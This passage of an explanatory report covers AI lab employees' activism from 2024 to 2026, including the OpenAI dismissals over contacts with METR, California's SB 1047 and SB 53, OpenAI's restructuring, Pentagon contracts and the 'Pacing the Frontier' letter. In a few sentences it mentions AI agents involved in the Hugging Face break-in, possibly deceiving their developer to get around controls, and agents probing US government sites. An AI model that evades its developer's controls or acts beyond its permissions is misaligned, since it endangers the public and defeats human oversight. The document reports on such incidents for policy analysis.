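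OpenAI's position on METR is less clear. According to Forlini, the company did not link the firings to the contacts with METR when it spoke to Fortune. But a statement that the misconduct went *beyond* dealings with an outside evaluator implies that those dealings were part of it, as Korbak and Balesni say they heard. METR declined to comment for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

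The claim of a chilling effect does not depend on who is right about the misconduct. If employees cannot tell which conversation with an auditor broke the rules, the cautious choice is to talk to auditors less. The evidence that this has happened is weak because it comes mainly from the three people with the strongest grievance. They feared that OpenAI would use the case to end or restrict its work with METR, but it had not done so when they wrote, and the company said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

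The 2024 concession helped them after they had left. Within about a week of the first report, they had published a detailed criticism of OpenAI under their own names, without having to choose between speaking and keeping equity they had already earned. The concession did not protect them while they were employees. A dismissed employee still loses the salary and usually any unvested equity, which can be a stronger reason for silence than any exit contract.

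Grassley's bill might not have changed the outcome either. It would give employees a remedy if an employer punished them for reporting a serious danger, but Korbak was discussing an investigation with a private nonprofit that his employer had brought in. A court probably would not treat that as whistleblowing. OpenAI could protect this kind of work more simply by writing down what its staff may tell an auditor and giving anyone it dismisses a written reason.

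## Employee letters on California's AI bills and on OpenAI's restructuring

Lab employees who could not persuade their managers could still write to officials with power over the companies. In 2024, current and former staff asked California's governor to sign an AI safety bill, but he vetoed it. In 2025, former OpenAI employees told a federal court and two state attorneys general that OpenAI's nonprofit should keep control of the company, and they got a good part of what they asked for.

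### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill went much further than President Biden's executive order, which used the same computing threshold. Before training, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and it could not have released the model if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance.

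The ban on release would have turned something like a conditional pause pledge into law, which companies could not have rewritten themselves the way Anthropic later rewrote its own pledge. But the bill left courts to decide what counted as "unreasonable", which gave companies reason to worry about how it would work.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

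### The employees' letters and the veto

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied to the company on 23 August 2024. They pointed out that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that OpenAI claimed it already did most of what the bill required. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden". They wrote that OpenAI had "chosen to fearmonger and offer excuses". This argument was more useful than another warning about catastrophe, because legislators could check it against OpenAI's published promises.

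On 9 September, after both houses had passed the bill, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta released a joint statement. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and the head of legal at Musk's xAI. Staff at three of the four companies contradicted their employer's position. But Axios did not say how many signatories still worked at the labs, so it is unclear how many took a risk by signing.

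Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous.
- It applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and ignored whether they used it in a high-risk setting.
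- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first two reasons conflict, since one suggests that the bill covered too little and the other that it covered too much. Senator Scott Wiener made a similar complaint in his response. The objection to size thresholds also looks weaker because a year later Newsom signed a bill that kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue threshold. His stated reasons therefore probably do not fully explain the veto. A lighter burden on the industry seems to have mattered at least as much.

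Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the employees had asked him to sign. According to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post from the campaign, more than 180 artists and the National Organization for Women also supported the bill, over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, and over 7,000 signed a petition. With so many other supporters, it would have been hard to tell how much the employees had influenced his decision if he had signed.

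He did accept their premise, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public. He then commissioned a working group on frontier models, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two other academics and policy experts. The group's final report, published in June 2025, became the basis for California's next attempt.

### How SB 53 differs

Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, Senate Bill 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025 he added transparency rules drawn from the working group's report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

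| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable; developer must be able to shut the model down | No ban and no shutdown requirement; large developers must follow their own published frameworks |
| Transparency | Published safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions | Published frameworks, a report with each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
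| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, for a short list of incidents that mostly involve actual harm; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

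Under SB 1047, a first fine could have reached about $10 million for the cheapest model covered, and far more for more expensive models. SB 53 caps every fine at $1 million, and its fuller duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But SB 53 lets the state fine a company for a missing document without showing that anyone was harmed or in danger. Only the attorney general can bring such a case.

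SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers, but it makes retaliation easier to prove for those it covers. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it would not cover a safety researcher's conversation with an outside testing group such as METR.

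Lawmakers' documents also show who influenced SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the 2023 extinction statement to explain why experts fear losing control of AI, and a footnote mentions a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote after leaving OpenAI. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, was one of the bill's more than 50 registered supporters, along with unions, parents' groups and Anthropic. The whistleblower section addresses the gap in existing law that the "Right to Warn" letter complained about. But tech workers had campaigned on related issues before. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) notes that a former Instagram employee had co-sponsored a California law letting workers discuss discrimination and harassment despite non-disclosure agreements.

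The industry's influence on the text is easier to document. According to the committee, legislators addressed opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower section and limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Researchers' warnings helped make the case for a law, but companies and their trade groups had much more influence over its terms.

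### What the labs have disclosed under SB 53

The major labs already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, as the legislature acknowledged in the law. The main change for them was that the state could now penalise a lab for ignoring its own framework. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it labs "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it lets companies weaken a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic had also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

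In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking that law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including ones on "loss of control" dangers. Before SB 53, failing to publish them would have broken a promise but not the law. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the claim as a possible violation.

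Less is known about incident reports. Companies send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must withhold them from public records requests. The office will publish its first anonymised summary of them no earlier than January 2027. It must also withhold the summaries of internal risks that large developers have to send, by default, every three months.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a bigger gap. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so a break-in at a software company does not fit them. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether OpenAI's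 agents met that definition. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" that the California, New York or Illinois law required a report.

SB 1047 might have covered the incident because it did not require anyone to have been hurt. Wiener now says that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the law. However, the committee's 2025 list of registered opponents includes several trade associations but not OpenAI.

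On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he was responding to alarm over rogue AI incidents and reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The employees had supported those ideas two years earlier, so they can claim to have been right. But the incidents explain why Newsom changed course when he did much better than the employees' support does.

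*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report is partly an assessment by the policy's own designers, because one contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group. He has since joined Anthropic.

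### New York's RAISE Act and the federal attempts to override state laws

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill it passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Singer and his co-writers say that SB 53 inspired New York's framework. That is more accurate for the amended version than for the bill legislators first passed.

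The RAISE Act still gives companies less time to report an incident than SB 53 does, with a deadline of 72 hours. It applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which must register with the state by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026. The state's new oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Hochul also said that New York might require a "kill switch" for AI, which resembles the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027.

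Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal state laws such as SB 53, but Congress could override them. In September 2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) presented the states' plans as a response to Congress's failure to act. New York went ahead with its portal two months later.

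### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work but would no longer control the business.

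State attorneys general oversee charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge its restructuring plan. OpenAI had a financial reason to settle with them, because SoftBank could reduce its planned investment if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard professor who had also supported SB 1047, represented them. The former employees argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company had used that control to recruit and reassure staff. They supported the legal argument with a firsthand account of what OpenAI had told its employees, which outsiders could not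 have given.

Later that month, more than 30 people signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter to the two attorneys general. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, Hinton, and scholars of law and economics. They asked the officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

On 5 May OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It still intended to create the public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it. OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

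The change came within two weeks of the open letter and matched its main request, but the plan was already under review and facing opposition when the former employees wrote. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing it since 2024. Dozens of California charities had been petitioning California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, since January 2025, and Meta had urged him to block the plan even earlier. Musk's lawsuit also added pressure, although the judge had refused in March to halt the restructuring and the case did not go to trial until 2026.

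OpenAI's explanation suggests that the attorneys general were the main cause, and their legal power makes this believable. The phrase "civic leaders" might include some of the letter's signatories, but it describes the charities better. The former employees probably strengthened a case that officials were already considering, but it is unclear whether the result would have been different without them.

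They also had an easier task than the staff who wrote to Newsom. Supporters of SB 1047 needed the governor to impose new duties on an industry that was lobbying against them. The attorneys general already had authority over the nonprofit and could get concessions by withholding approval the company needed.

### Who can halt a release

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after agreeing to conditions with both attorneys general. Several of them concern safety:

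- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
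- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's, where the chair can only observe.

The power to halt a release therefore belongs to a committee of the nonprofit's directors, chaired at the time by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither attorney general can order a halt under these terms, though both can try to enforce the agreement. The explicit power to halt applies to releases, so OpenAI could keep training a model after the committee blocked its release.

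OpenAI had already said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns, but it could have withdrawn that power on its own. After October 2025, withdrawing it would require OpenAI to break or renegotiate a commitment to two state law enforcement officials.

The "Not For Private Gain" campaigners did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns, and the nonprofit ended up with about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The nonprofit's control depends on its right to choose the corporation's directors, and at first nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on that board.

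## Staff letters and resignations over military use

The usual example of a staff letter that worked is the one Google employees wrote in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon, but both companies signed contracts with it.

### Google and Project Maven

Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven in March 2018. In April, employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprinted their requests that he cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* reported more than 3,100 signatures, and Software Ethics Casebook's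 *April 2018 Open Letter* put the later total at nearly 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned in May.

Google's managers resisted at first but then let the contract expire. On 7 June the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, as well as surveillance that broke international norms. Casilli (2018) noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing* that this was less than the employees had requested, because Google said it would still work with the military.

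The case for crediting the protest is strong. Google first defended a profitable contract, then gave it up within months for no obvious commercial reason. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), a first-hand account by a former DeepMind research scientist, quotes a New York Times report that Pentagon officials still blamed the employees in 2026. Turner adds that the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018.

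Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months, until 4 February 2025, when the company removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It could do this because nobody outside the company had the power to enforce them. Project Maven had meanwhile continued without Google. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that by 2026 Maven allowed 20 people to do targeting work that had once taken 2,000. Its AI model was Anthropic's Claude.

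### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic already had a $200 million contract to supply the military, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). But it did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree.

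Restricting AI to lawful uses prevents less than it seems to. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers. Using AI to analyse enough of that data may amount to mass surveillance. Anthropic thought its models were not yet reliable enough for use in weapons.

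Anthropic refused on the Thursday. On the Friday Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* called an unprecedented move against an American company. He initially claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in their civilian business, but later dropped that claim.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

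While Anthropic's deadline was running, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

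A company that refused alone would lose out to a competitor, as it would if it paused alone. The signatories hoped that openness between the two workforces would help, but their signatures showed only the staff's position. The executives, who would decide whether to sign a contract, made no joint promise.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by the evening of 26 February. Two days later, *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) put the numbers at 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later reported a combined total of almost 1,000. The 573 were about 0.3% of the nearly 200,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 93 were about 1%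 of OpenAI's staff, if it employed close to 10,000 people.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's order. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, that it shared Anthropic's two limits and had added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But it had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. It published part of the contract and announced stronger wording on 2 March. Google signed its own contract in April.

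| Subject | OpenAI, 27 February | OpenAI, 2 March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | Unchanged | "Any lawful" government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, within the terms of existing law | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | A non-binding statement that the military "should not" do it |
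| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged | A non-binding statement that the military "should not" do it without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Unchanged | Google must adjust them at the government's request |

The Pentagon also affirmed in March that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

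The new surveillance wording closed the gap that Jain had described, at least for deliberate surveillance. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said it had become clear over the weekend that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" (TechRadar, *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Criticism almost certainly caused the change, but it came from lawyers and from customers who boycotted ChatGPT as well as from staff. The new text most closely matches the lawyers' objection. The staff letter probably added to the pressure, but it did not mention purchased data.

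The limit on weapons was weaker and did not change. It applies only where existing rules already require human control, so it adds little to them. OpenAI mainly argued that its models would run only in the cloud, while an autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The Center for AI Safety read the contract as allowing autonomous "kill chains", the steps from choosing a target to striking it. OpenAI's argument holds for a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for other machines to attack.

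Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in OpenAI's robotics division, announced her resignation on 7 March. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but thought OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon deal too quickly, without enough deliberation about surveillance and lethal autonomy (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon*). Some reports called her the head of robotics, but OpenAI said she neither led the division nor worked as a researcher (The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026). She resigned five days after OpenAI announced the contract's new wording, so her resignation cannot have caused it, and no later change to the contract is known.

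### Google's contract and the later resignations

Turner thought Google would ignore 100 ordinary engineers who quit but might listen to a few who were hard to replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner found no evidence that he had threatened to leave.

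The brief added to officials' worries that Google might back out again, as it had in 2018, according to the New York Times report that Turner quotes. The protest may therefore have delayed Google's contract, though it is unclear by how much.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, referred him to senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment.

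In April, more than 560 employees, including over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work (ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*). They went further than the February signatories because they did not think Google could enforce limits on uses it could not see. The press reported Google's deal on 27 April. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

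Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, as saying that Google's contract lacked even the guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to contain. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published less of its contract. Staff at both companies had protested, but only OpenAI is known to have tightened its terms, and it had also faced a customer boycott and close public scrutiny. This suggests that outside pressure had more effect than the staff letters. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's first version was already stricter than Google's.

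Turner resigned, and more departures followed:

- In June a Google director left over the military contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026).
- Dean left in August. Turner welcomed this as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported it as part of a wider upheaval at DeepMind.
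- In October two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work. Kirsch said Google appeared to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews.

Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, arguing that stating facts was not criticism. If she described the contract correctly, at least some DeepMind staff still face the kind of restriction that OpenAI gave up in 2024. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under a consistent process and forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns.

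Google has not accepted every military project. Turner mentions that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But a review can stop a project only if Google knows what the project is for, and a contract that allows use for any lawful purpose does not specify this.

### Military use in late 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use AI on classified networks: Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). The platform ran on Google's Gemini models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok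 were added in August.

Anthropic kept its limits, and in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In August a federal judge in California had called the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic "unlawful retaliation" and blocked it, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

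### What had changed since 2018

Anthropic risked more by refusing the Pentagon than Google did in 2018, even though Google dropped a bid for a contract worth 50 times as much as Anthropic's. The Pentagon's label threatened Anthropic's sales to any company that also supplied the military. Google had risked losing the Pentagon as a customer, but the Pentagon had not threatened its sales to others.

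The Pentagon also had more suppliers to choose from. OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours, and by late April Google could argue that refusing would only leave it behind its competitors. Companies that sympathised with Anthropic also signed. Microsoft, for example, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in March and was among the eight companies announced in May.

Government pressure does not fully explain why Google's terms were so weak. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and Google signed almost two months after OpenAI published them. Google could at least have asked for the same guarantee on surveillance.

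Google's employees had less bargaining power after years of layoffs and found it harder to organise. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 Google did not announce the Pentagon contract to staff, and a DeepMind researcher said many had not heard of it. The work was also harder to refuse, because Maven was a separate project that Google could leave, whereas the military now uses the same general-purpose Gemini models that Google sells to everyone else.

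## The July 2026 letter asking for a way to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, staff at the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their companies could support this request much more easily than the demand of Google and OpenAI employees who protested about military work that year and wanted their companies to turn down contracts.

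*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the leading companies believe they could be close to automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, say when pacing should begin, or describe the tools for it.

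The text was general enough to attract people who disagreed about what should come next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

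### Who signed, compared with 2023

The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). The count passed 1,200 the next day and reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, signed as employees of other labs. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement within hours.

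| Point | March 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Mostly professors, founders and nonprofit heads, among the prominent names | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Who should act | All labs; failing them, governments | The US government |
| What they should do | Halt training above the level of GPT-4 for at least six months | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing |
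| When | Immediately | No date for any slowdown |
| Response of the largest labs | None announced a pause | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |

The 2026 signatories knew much more about the systems they were worried about. They also took less risk than most employees who protest, at least at the two companies that endorsed the text. One signatory was a chief executive, so the statement was partly an industry's request for help from its government.

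Amodei had not changed his mind about the earlier letter. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted to use the slowdown to develop outside audits and ways of tracking large computing facilities. Neither task required a more powerful model. If governments and labs had finished that work, the 2026 signatories might have had less reason to write that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing.

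### Asking for rules while lobbying against them

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that tech companies had a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". Axios reported that his example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in Massachusetts and other states. The example is damaging because labs cannot coordinate their pace without such checks.

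OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including a policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, admitted that it did not have this policy yet and called that "the big issue". By late September the company had introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing incidents, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Altman also spoke in favour of independent auditors and shared standards that month, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

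None of this explains the lobbying against audit bills. A company can consistently prefer one national rule to many state rules, but that defence works only if the company pushes for the national rule as hard as it fights the state ones.

The criticism applies less to Anthropic. The day before the statement appeared, Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In November he argued that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

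OpenAI, but not Anthropic, had also signed a letter dated 24 July defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so widespread release of the most capable models would make it harder to control the pace of development.

### The US government's response

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, backed the statement on 4 August in a press release headed *STATEMENT* (2026). He also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the signatories had not requested.

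The Trump administration had already shown it was willing to hold back individual models. Besides the suspension at Anthropic, it had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reported. But it did not want to slow development as a whole. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, ruled out a pause in early September, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

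The signatories had asked for an international effort because no country wants to slow down alone. Bessent's argument counts against a pause by the United States alone, which they had not proposed. If China's refusal is the obstacle, it is worth finding out whether China would accept a slowdown that both sides could verify.

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington later that month. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that after their meeting ended on 25 September, the White House said they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. AsiaOne described an agreement to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on keeping the technology safe. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue",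 which would meet by November. According to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Accounts differ on how firm this was. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described only an agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss how the two countries would notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". Xi said that AI must remain under human control. Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

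An incident channel lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong. It does not measure how fast either country's labs are moving, and neither government promised to limit that speed. The agreement fits the summer's break-ins by AI agents better than it fits the signatories' worry about automated research, so the break-ins are the more likely cause. The two governments could still use the dialogue to negotiate the pace of AI development, if both want to.

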